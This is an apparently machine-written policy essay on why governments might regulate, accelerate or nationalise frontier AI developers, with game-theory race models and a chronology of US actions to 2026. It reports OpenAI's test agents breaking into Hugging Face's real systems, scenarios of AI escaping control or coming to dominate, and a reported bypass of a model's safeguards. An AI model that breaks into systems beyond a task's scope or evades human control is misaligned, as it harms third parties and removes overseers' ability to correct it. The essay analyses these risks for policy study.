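# Fear of AI risk, fear of losing the AI race, and the case for state control of AI developers

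## What are the two fears, and what can a government do to an AI developer?

State control of artificial intelligence (AI) developers is a government's power to decide what the companies that build AI systems may release, what they must disclose or supply and, in the most extreme case, who owns them. The debate is mostly about frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the leading ones are American-owned, so much of the debate concerns what a US president and Congress can do, and would want to do.

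Officials who argue for or against state control of AI developers tend to give one of two reasons. Risk fear is a government's concern that AI itself could cause grave harm, through misuse, accident or loss of control. Race fear is its concern that a rival state will gain a decisive advantage by reaching advanced AI first. Both terms are labels for motives that officials describe in their own words.

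Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, clearly expressed the fear of AI risk to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026. He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the British state body that studies the dangers of advanced models, warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that the Institute believes this but is not certain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the Institute also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. These are expert judgements about what may happen, but Burnham also had a more tangible case of misuse. The week before, attackers who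 have not yet been identified had used AI tools against Britain's Department for Work and Pensions.

The plainest official text on race fear is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June 2026 on AI in national security. In it, President Donald Trump wrote that one purpose of adopting AI was for the United States to keep "technical overmatch against our adversaries and strategic competitors", overmatch being a military word for clear superiority. Lael Brainard, economic adviser to President Joe Biden, had already written in her October 2024 *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (2024) that keeping the American lead in the most advanced models would be vital for national security.

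The same politician or government can hold both fears, so countries and politicians can't be sorted neatly by fear. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in December 2026 that he was "incredibly worried" about human extinction from AI, and in the same answer that Britain could reduce the risks in the long term only if it built the technology at home (LBC, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*). His second worry was dependence on foreign companies, which is close to the fear of losing the race, but not the same. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found a similar pairing in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026 and which describes AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

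### Why the state has to deal with companies

A government with either fear must act on private firms, because private firms have the technology. Brainard attributed the American lead to an innovative private sector, an ability to attract global talent, strength in chip design, and capital that moves quickly toward expected returns. Public money played a much smaller part at the frontier. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies AI policy, put private funding for the industry above $1 trillion in 2024 and its workforce in the tens of thousands.

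Few firms can develop frontier AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) note that frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. The chip supply is also concentrated. Convergence put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 per cent in 2024. A state that wants to steer frontier AI therefore has only a few companies to persuade or compel.

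The US government also has little expertise of its own to judge what AI developers tell it. Its counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has an annual budget of about $10 million, according to the Associated Press. That is roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

### Eight forms of control

The table lists the main forms of state control, roughly from weakest to strongest. The liability column shows who pays if a model harms someone, and it simplifies the law considerably.

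| Form | Who decides | Who owns the company | Who bears the liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The company, which can withdraw | Private shareholders | The company |
| Reporting duties | The company, though the legislature decides what it must disclose | Private shareholders | The company, with penalties if it fails to report |
| Licensing | A regulator, on whether training or release may go ahead | Private shareholders | The company, unless the statute limits claims |
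| Procurement terms | Company and government, by contract | Private shareholders | The company, with some protection where it follows government specifications |
| Compulsory orders | The government, on what the company supplies and to whom first | Private shareholders | The company, with protection for acts that the order requires |
| Equity stakes | The board, subject to the state's votes or vetoes | Private shareholders and the state | The company; the state risks its investment |
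| Centralised project | The government | The state, or private contractors under its direction | The state and its contractors, as their contracts and the law divide it |
| Outright ownership | The government | The state | The state or its company, so far as the law lets people sue them |

The order is rough, because a regulator that can refuse a licence has more power over a company than a treasury with a passive 10 per cent stake.

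Even a voluntary arrangement can give officials a say in who gets early access to an AI model. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), federal agencies are to build classified tests of AI models' abilities in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. Developers can legally decline to take part. Trump also wrote that nothing in the section on this arrangement authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, but Congress could still create a licensing system by statute.

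Reporting duties have so far come mainly from American states. California and New York require safety reports from AI developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic both backed a similar Illinois bill, SB 315. Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes Chris Lehane of OpenAI as explaining the company's support by saying that if enough big states pass similar laws, they will create a national standard in practice. Under a reporting duty, a company must tell the public or a regulator what it is doing, but it doesn't have to stop.

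Under licensing, a company has to wait until it hears from the regulator, and that delay matters to people who fear losing the AI race. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, puts the American lead over China at six to nine months and warns that the country could lose it through overregulation. If he is right about the lead, a three-month review would use up between a third and a half of it, assuming the company stops work while it waits. The objection is therefore much stronger against licences for training than against licences for release, because a company waiting to release one model could carry on training the next.

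Procurement gives the state influence as a customer. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump's memorandum of June 2026 told the national security agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source AI and to ensure that the systems they field are robust, steerable and controllable. Such requirements apply to a developer through its contracts, and a developer that dislikes them can ordinarily decline the sale and lose the revenue. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised the question of what happens when the government does not accept a refusal.

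A company cannot refuse a compulsory order. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 US law, lets the president issue a rated order, which a company must accept and fill ahead of its other business. Requisition is more drastic, because the state takes property and pays compensation. Officials could in principle requisition chips or a copy of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and leave the company in private hands.

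A government can influence an AI developer from inside by taking an equity stake. The rights attached to the stake matter more than its size. A "golden share" carries a veto over major decisions and may cost very little, while a much larger block of non-voting stock pays dividends but gives no control. Current proposals for public stakes in AI companies differ in which rights the state would get.

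In a centralised project, a single government-led programme takes over a country's frontier AI development. The government need not buy the companies, because they can do the work as contractors. Barnett and Scher describe an American version in which the government races to build advanced AI and to gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. They compare it with a "light-touch" world, close to the present one, in which private developers face limited intervention. They judge that the project lowers the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people can access the models, but raises the risk of war from medium to high. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both. These are two researchers' judgements, and their institute favours an international halt over either course. Still, they are a reason not to read the table as a scale of safety, since a stronger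 form of control may reduce one danger but not another.

The last item on the list is nationalisation, the transfer of a company's ownership or of full control over it to the state. It also affects liability. Someone harmed by a private developer's model can sue the developer under ordinary law, but government involvement can weaken that claim well before the state owns anything. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if it met reasonably precise specifications that the government had approved and warned officials of the dangers it knew about. The DPA similarly protects companies from damages for what they do to comply with an order. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government over the negligence of federal employees but excludes decisions that involve policy discretion, which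 might well include a decision to deploy a powerful model. It is uncertain how courts would apply these rules to frontier AI, but it seems possible that a victim would recover less from a nationalised developer than from a private one.

### Soft nationalisation

Soft nationalisation covers much of the range between a voluntary commitment and a buy-out. The state builds up influence over companies through contracts, orders, security rules or board seats, without taking ownership. A 2024 paper from Convergence Analysis established the term in the AI debate. Its researchers disagreed with a popular prediction that the US government would gather frontier AI into a new Manhattan Project, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. They noted that several of the companies were worth more than $1 trillion each and that their AI laboratories were tightly bound into the rest of the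 business. They also thought policymakers would probably fear that a takeover would damage the American lead, and that officials could get most of what they wanted by cheaper means.

The paper lists thirteen sets of such means, or policy levers. They cover the oversight and management of companies, joint projects with government, limits on development, customers, uses and computing power, rules for staff, research secrecy, cybersecurity, the containment of models, shareholding and special taxes. Each set ranges from mild to severe. Oversight ranges from monitoring to stationing officials permanently inside the company, as the US nuclear regulator does with inspectors at power plants. In management, the state might only supply an adviser, or it might appoint the executives, which is roughly what happened at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. Measures on computing power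 range from compulsory reporting to public ownership of the largest clusters.

From this list, Convergence predicted that officials would add controls step by step in response to events, with full nationalisation as a last resort, and that the boundary between regulation and nationalisation would blur. Barnett and Scher, writing a year later, also expected governments to become more involved as AI gained military and economic importance. They found no credible account of how the light-touch world would stay stable.

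By mid-2026 the president had set up pre-release testing and was expanding federal purchases of AI for national security, but he had also disclaimed any licensing power under his own order. He had withdrawn an earlier draft of that order because he thought it "could have been a blocker" to the lead over China, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others and to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). So the prediction holds up reasonably well for levers that help the government to use AI or learn about it, and less well for those that would slow a company down. Convergence's researchers had expected something like this, because they thought Washington would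 not slow frontier development without an international agreement that included China.

Soft nationalisation can also be defined too broadly. An early critic pointed out that most American industries face heavy regulation, but nobody says the state has nationalised them, softly or otherwise, because contracts and inspections are too ordinary to deserve the name. Convergence's researchers largely agreed, at least about monitoring and oversight. If every new rule counts as a step towards nationalisation, almost any policy will appear to confirm the prediction. The term is more useful if it covers only cases in which the state gains a continuing say in how a company runs its business, such as through a board seat or control over who may work there, and excludes requirements such as publishing a safety report.

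### Restraint and compulsion

Even where regulation shades into nationalisation, one can usually tell whether the state is restraining a company or making it produce something. A company can always satisfy a restraint by doing nothing, for example by leaving a model unreleased or closing the product line. A rated order removes that option and commits the company's staff and computing power to a purpose that officials have chosen. Convergence's list includes both kinds of control but does little to separate them. Requiring approval for large training runs is a restraint, while in one of its imagined scenarios, an arms race with China in 2029, the government requires companies to devote substantial resources to military AI.

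Risk fear often leads to restraint and race fear to compulsion, but either fear can lead to either measure. American export controls on advanced chips restrain the companies that sell them, largely because of the race with China. A law that forced developers to hand over models for safety testing would be compulsion motivated by risk fear.

Compulsion also has a practical limit that restraint lacks. An official can order a company to deliver an existing model and check that it has arrived. But an order to invent a better one depends on researchers who may resign or do half-hearted work, and people outside the laboratory would find it hard to tell half-hearted work from a sincere attempt that failed.

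## How do the two fears combine to produce regulation, acceleration or takeover?

A government can hold each fear weakly or strongly, which gives four combinations. Each leads one to expect a different policy.

| | Weak race fear | Strong race fear |
|---|---|---|
| Weak risk fear | Little action beyond ordinary consumer and competition law | Acceleration, through fewer rules, subsidies and export controls |
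| Strong risk fear | Regulation, through testing, licences or limits on training | Pressure for direct control, through compulsory orders, a centralised project or nationalisation |

A government that worries about harm but cares little who reaches advanced AI first is free to slow its companies down. If it worries only about a rival, it has reason to remove whatever slows them. A government with both fears will dislike both policies, because regulation may let the rival take the lead and acceleration may cause a disaster. Direct control then looks attractive because officials could, at least in principle, pool the country's chips, stop its companies from racing one another, guard the model weights against spies and decide when to spend time on safety.

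Either fear can lead to a proposal for a state project without much help from the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites an example of each. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. In 2023, Samuel Hammond published a *Politico* essay titled "We need a Manhattan project for AI safety".

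The pressure predicted in the table may have no effect if a government lacks the money, legal power or staff to take over an AI developer. A government with both fears could also agree with its rival that both will slow down. Whether it prefers such an agreement to control at home depends largely on whether it expects the rival to keep its word. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, is the usual tool for that question.

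### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can gain speed by skimping on safety. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the work down, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

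Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At zero enmity a team doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, which measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams are close in capability and a little corner-cutting can decide the race. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

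If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium level of safety is μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams and *n* is the number of teams. When safety is below the maximum, doubling either the enmity or the number of teams halves it.

Less intuitively, more information about the teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, the paper's formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and about 42 per cent if everyone knows everything. A team that knows a rival is just behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead, while a team without that information can only weigh the average odds. With five teams, the figures are 60, 67 and 67 per cent. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for capabilities to be public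 than for each team to know only its own.

The finding concerns knowledge of a rival's capabilities, so it does not count against letting inspectors check a rival's precautions. Such inspections might well build trust, and Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can get in the way of agreements.

"Racing to the Precipice" suggests encouraging groups to merge, which gives some support to a centralised project. But if the US government merged its own companies, it would still have a foreign rival, which the merger might alarm. In the model's no-information formula, cutting the number of teams from five to two while enmity rises from 0.4 to 1 leaves safety unchanged.

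The model also provides an argument for racing. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, so a team with a bigger lead takes more precautions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in a 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss. He wanted the United States to keep a "healthy lead" so that it could, if necessary, give up part of that lead to make AI safe. In the model, though, teams receive their capabilities by chance and cannot work to increase them. The model therefore shows why a lead is useful to a country that already has one, but not whether racing to gain one is worth the danger.

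The model's percentages are not based on data, so they mean little outside the model. Its creators also list simplifications, including that all teams are equally hostile to each other and that information is perfectly clear. They exclude the case in which a team hates its rival enough to prefer a disaster to the rival's victory.

### A worked example with two countries

An invented example with two countries shows how much the outcome depends on the size of each fear. For each country, winning the race without a disaster is worth 100, a rival's win without a disaster is worth *V*, and a disaster is worth 0. A low *V* therefore means a strong fear of losing. Each country chooses to be careful or fast. The risk of disaster is 5 per cent if the winner was careful and 20 per cent if it was fast. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, but a fast country beats a careful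 one 80 per cent of the time.

Suppose *V* is 20 and one country goes fast while the other is careful. The fast country wins 80 per cent of the time and avoids disaster in 80 per cent of those wins, which is worth 64. The careful rival wins the other 20 per cent of the time, almost always safely, which adds 3.8, for a total of 67.8. The table gives the other totals, from the point of view of the country named first.

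| | Both careful | Fast against careful | Both fast | Careful against fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V* = 20, 20% risk when fast | 57 | 67.8 | 48 | 31.8 |
| *V* = 80, 20% risk when fast | 85.5 | 79.2 | 72 | 70.2 |
| *V* = 20, 50% risk when fast | 57 | 43.8 | 30 | 27 |

In the top row, each country does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 67.8 instead of 57 if the rival is careful, and 48 instead of 31.8 if the rival goes fast. So both countries race and each ends up with 48, when each could have had 57 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful wouldn't help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

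When *V* rises to 80, a country that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too (85.5 against 79.2). If it expects the rival to go fast, it does better by going fast as well (72 against 70.2). Mutual care is now stable if each country trusts the other, and mutual racing is stable if neither does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. A country doesn't need much trust to be careful, because care is the better choice whenever it thinks the chance of its rival being careful is above 22 per cent.

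The bottom row has the same structure for a different reason. Race fear is as strong as in the top row, but the danger of going fast is so large that the government does better by being careful if its rival is careful too. Direct control is most tempting here, where both fears are high. The government would much rather everyone were careful, but if it doesn't trust the rival, it will want to go fast, and it may want its own officials in charge while it does.

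The example also shows that moderate fear of AI risk doesn't change the outcome if fear of losing the race is strong. With *V* at 20, mutual care becomes stable only if the danger of going fast exceeds about a third, but the original 20 per cent is enough if *V* is 58 or more. A government may therefore accept much of what AI experts say about risk and still accelerate, without any mistake in its reasoning.

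The example assumes two equally capable countries that choose once and for all and cannot sabotage or attack each other. It also assumes probabilities that nobody really knows, and it lets governments set the pace, when in practice companies do the work and may resist. Disaster is scored only 20 points below a rival's win, which is far too small a gap for anyone who has extinction in mind. If disaster is worth −100, mutual care becomes stable even in the first case, but barely, since a country expects 52 from staying careful and 50.8 from abandoning care.

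*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, presents a fuller model that covers several of these gaps. In it, two states, which may be unequal, decide whether to pause work on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly everything. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on expert surveys, and a state can lose more in a catastrophe than it could gain by winning.

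Two states deciding whether to pause or race can face four situations. If catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause whatever the other does. If they fear catastrophe less than a rival's victory, both race, most readily when they are nearly level. Between these two cases is a trust dilemma. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. The American lead, which David Sacks estimates at six to nine months, might therefore make a pause look safe to Washington and give Beijing a reason not to join it.

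### The case against racing, and the replies

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two assumptions that they think the case for racing needs, then argue that these assumptions make racing a bad idea. The first is that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, understand this and care above all about survival.

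If so, a rival will see an American ASI project as a threat to its existence, above all because ASI might disable its nuclear deterrent. It will have reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished, perhaps with limited cyber operations or conventional strikes. The United States could avoid this only if the rival hadn't noticed the importance of ASI, the project stayed a near-perfect secret, or the rival was confident of winning. But a rival that hasn't noticed isn't racing, secrecy is unlikely in a project that large, and a confident rival means a close race with no time to spare for safety. Spying makes the American position worse, because a rival that can steal the research will keep up, and one that can't has more reason to attack.

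If the project survives, gaining a decisive advantage over every other military and AI system will probably require its AI to improve very quickly, which is when control methods are most likely to fail. An uncontrolled system that could overpower any military would also threaten the state that built it. If officials do keep control, a handful of people will hold an overwhelming advantage over everyone else in the United States, which makes a coup far easier. The risk of a coup is especially serious under direct state control, because a race would push the project towards secrecy and haste.

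Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is greater than one in nine, so they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

This result depends on the payoffs, however, and people who favour racing would choose different ones. For someone who thinks that winning alone would be worth 15, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a rational state goes ahead. The United States believes that its ASI would escape control with a probability of 10 per cent, but that if it holds back there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds ASI, with results that Washington considers equally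 bad. The United States therefore builds ASI. A way to lower the 20 per cent would change its mind, so much of the argument depends on verification.

Experts disagree on that point. Katzke and Futerman expect an ASI project's enormous data centres to distinguish it from civilian AI, but note that cheaper or more widely distributed training would weaken the claim. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of expert papers from Perry World House, argues overall that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. The doubt seems reasonable, because the companies that might build ASI also use huge data centres for commercial models.

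A government can also reject the assumption of a decisive advantage and still not want to fall behind. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the more common view in Washington when they wrote was that the United States should keep a general technological lead, whether or not anyone builds ASI. Their argument doesn't apply to this weaker fear of losing the race, which is enough to motivate deregulation but hardly justifies nationalising a company.

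Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Supporters promise that this would bring security, which assumes that deregulation creates a lasting lead, that regulation significantly slows innovation, and that the extra speed brings more security than the lost oversight did. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up oversight for a lead may soon lose the lead as well. Well-designed rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. And deregulation would make it easier for hostile groups to use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, whichever country is ahead.

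I think the point about misuse is the hardest to answer, because people can misuse a powerful model without winning a race. The other two points are weaker. A leader can stay ahead by producing new advances even if each one spreads within months, and a few months may contain a great deal of progress if AI begins to speed up AI research. Abiri notes that much of the research on regulation concerns environmental rules, and a factory that fits a filter is in a different position from a developer waiting for permission to train its next model. But if he is right that good rules slow developers only a little, the two fears conflict much less than the four combinations suggest. A government with both fears could regulate its companies and keep its lead, and would have little reason to take them over.

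### Is anyone else racing?

Talk of an AI race can be dangerous even if there isn't one. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of the race story from those of an actual race, and warned of corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. In later work quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

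Some of those actors had a commercial interest. According to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, industry cited the race with China as a reason to oppose a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. The same argument later helped to justify public investment, subsidies and export controls, though the export controls hurt Nvidia and Oracle by closing a large market to them. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

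Rendall and colleagues add that neither country is behaving quite as expected in an arms race. The secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear race are largely missing, and Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The researchers worry that China may start racing because Americans keep saying it already is. American officials have misjudged a rival's progress before, with the German atomic bomb and the missile gap.

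People who think the race is real also have evidence. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a path to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. On this view, as Roussel and colleagues report it, a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Alibaba's plan isn't government policy, but the American race also consists mostly of private companies spending their own money. Even Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote in 2018 that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI.

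A lobbyist's interest in a claim does not make it false. There is better evidence that the United States and China are competing strongly in AI than that the Chinese state has a project to reach superintelligence first. The difference matters for state control because ordinary competition might justify export controls or faster permits for data centres, but justifying a government-run crash programme would take evidence of something closer to such a state project.

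### What war games and *AI 2027* suggest about takeover

A government with both fears may still leave companies alone for years, then act after a particular event. Nobody has observed a takeover of a frontier developer, so people study possible triggers through written scenarios and tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis.

Katzke and Futerman describe a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues about a race to radically transformative AI. States that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, since the players had reason to see the leader's AI as a threat to their existence. The game is only indirectly relevant to takeovers. A government that expected an attack on its data centres would want soldiers to guard them and officials to know what went on inside, which might be hard to arrange while the company remained fully independent.

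The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes a passage in which the decision-makers believe they must continue to build more capable AI or "catastrophically lose to China". They ask what would happen if AI threatened nuclear deterrence, or if someone found evidence of AIs going rogue. The scenario has two endings: "Slowdown", in which safety regulation leads to enormously beneficial AI, and "Race", in which AIs come to dominate. Abiri reads the scenario as showing how leaked model weights could wipe out a safety advantage, and how a faster race would leave less time for diplomacy and push governments towards coercion.

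Theft of model weights, a threat to the nuclear deterrent and evidence of an AI out of control are all plausible triggers for a takeover. Theft best fits the four combinations of the two fears because it would strengthen both. The rival would suddenly catch up, and it might take fewer precautions with a dangerous model. A rogue AI would more likely lead to a halt if no rival were close.

This is still weak evidence. Scenario writers choose what happens, and a detailed story seems more likely than it is. A story with ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. The critic at Perry World House calls *AI 2027* "speculative science fiction". War games let the players surprise the designers, but the designers still decide how powerful the AI becomes and what each side knows, and the players risk nothing by starting a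 war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, although they think an attack more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The game would be better evidence if serving officials played it many times, under different assumptions about the AI, and took over the companies at similar points each time.

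## What have governments done under these fears since 2022?

Government decisions are better evidence than war games because the officials who make them have something to lose. If the four combinations of fear are a good guide, a government that already fears a rival should move towards direct control of AI developers when it also comes to fear AI. The United States is the best test so far. President Biden's administration moderately feared both AI and losing the race. Trump's second administration began in 2025 with a strong fear of losing the race and little visible fear of AI risk, but alarming models and accidents in 2026 gave it reason to fear both.

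| Step | Fear that officials cited | What it did | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, October 2022 | Race, chiefly with China's military | Required licences to sell China advanced chips and the tools to make them | Exporters |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Mostly risk | Made developers report on very large models | Developers, until January 2025 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Mostly race | Recommended fewer rules, faster permits and more AI exports | Nobody directly |
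| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Race | Ordered an AI platform for scientific research | The Energy Department |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Race | Ordered legal challenges to state AI laws | Federal agencies |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | Both | Invited developers to share models before release | Federal agencies |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Risk | Obtained promises of controls and audits from six companies | Nobody legally |
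| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Both | Began a 120-day review of policy | Its members |
| Justice Department task force, November 2026 | Misuse and race | Coordinated prosecutions and lawsuits | The department's own offices |

Only the first two steps put a new legal duty on companies, and both came from Biden.

### Chips, reporting duties and a change of president

Three weeks before the Commerce Department issued the chip controls, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The rules required a licence to sell China the chips best suited to training AI, and the department would usually refuse one. The department cited China's use of advanced computing in weapons and surveillance. So officials had a general military race in mind, and the idea of a race to superintelligence became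 common in Washington only later.

Fear of AI risk first led to voluntary commitments. Seven companies, including OpenAI, made them in July 2023, and they were meant to ensure that products were safe before release, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023). Biden went further in October with Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Using the Defense Production Act, he required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations (individual calculations) and to share the results of safety tests, but they didn't need permission to train or release anything.

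Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so the reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. He did so because his White House weighed the two fears differently than the previous one had, not because of new evidence about the danger. Models that treat "the United States" as a single player with fixed preferences leave out the effect of a change of president, which a rival would have to consider when deciding whether to trust an American promise.

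The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, recommended that officials test frontier models for cyber and biological dangers but did not require developers to cooperate. That November, Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which directed the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a research platform. The order compared the mission's urgency with that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission was less centralised than this suggests, because AI companies could join as partners and keep their own models and staff. Both steps fit the acceleration one would expect from a government that strongly fears losing the AI race and has little fear of AI risk.

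### Claude Mythos Preview and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited its release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers hadn't known about, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*.

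The administration's response became weaker with each draft. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that an early, unsigned version would have made vetting before release mandatory. The version that Trump was due to sign on 21 May was voluntary but gave the government up to 90 days with each model. He withdrew it out of concern for the lead over China, and the order he signed on 2 June allowed only 30 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Fear of AI risk prompted the order, but fear of losing the race led the administration to remove most of what might have slowed developers.

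Executive Order 14409 imposes firm duties only on the government. The White House gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian agencies' computers. It gave the Treasury the same deadline to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The White House said on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

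Some critics thought even this voluntary scheme gave officials too much power. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told reporters that the director of the National Security Agency had so much discretion over which models to examine that the government could use the scheme against companies it was quarrelling with, such as Anthropic. Others complained of secrecy. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to publish its framework for reviewing models, since Congress needed to see it before writing a law.

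Officials also showed soon afterwards that they could restrain a developer without a licensing law. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of a later Mythos model. Officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards but gave no specifics. Amazon Web Services, which hosts AI models for customers, had reportedly raised the alarm. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

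The details are still disputed, and it is unclear which official had the authority to make such a decision. Several AI executives reportedly came to believe that the US government expected early access to their models, whatever the order's terms. A company that believes this may not feel free to refuse, even though it legally can.

### From the Hugging Face breach to the Super Intelligence Force

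Mythos raised the fear of misuse, and the next incident was closer to a loss of control. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) could hack, the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. About a week later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and in August it announced a temporary pause in part of its training.

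The main federal response came on 29 September, when Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control each company promised. Engineers would monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and in particular make sure it did not break into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, an outside auditor would check it again, and an independent committee of the board would receive both sets of findings.

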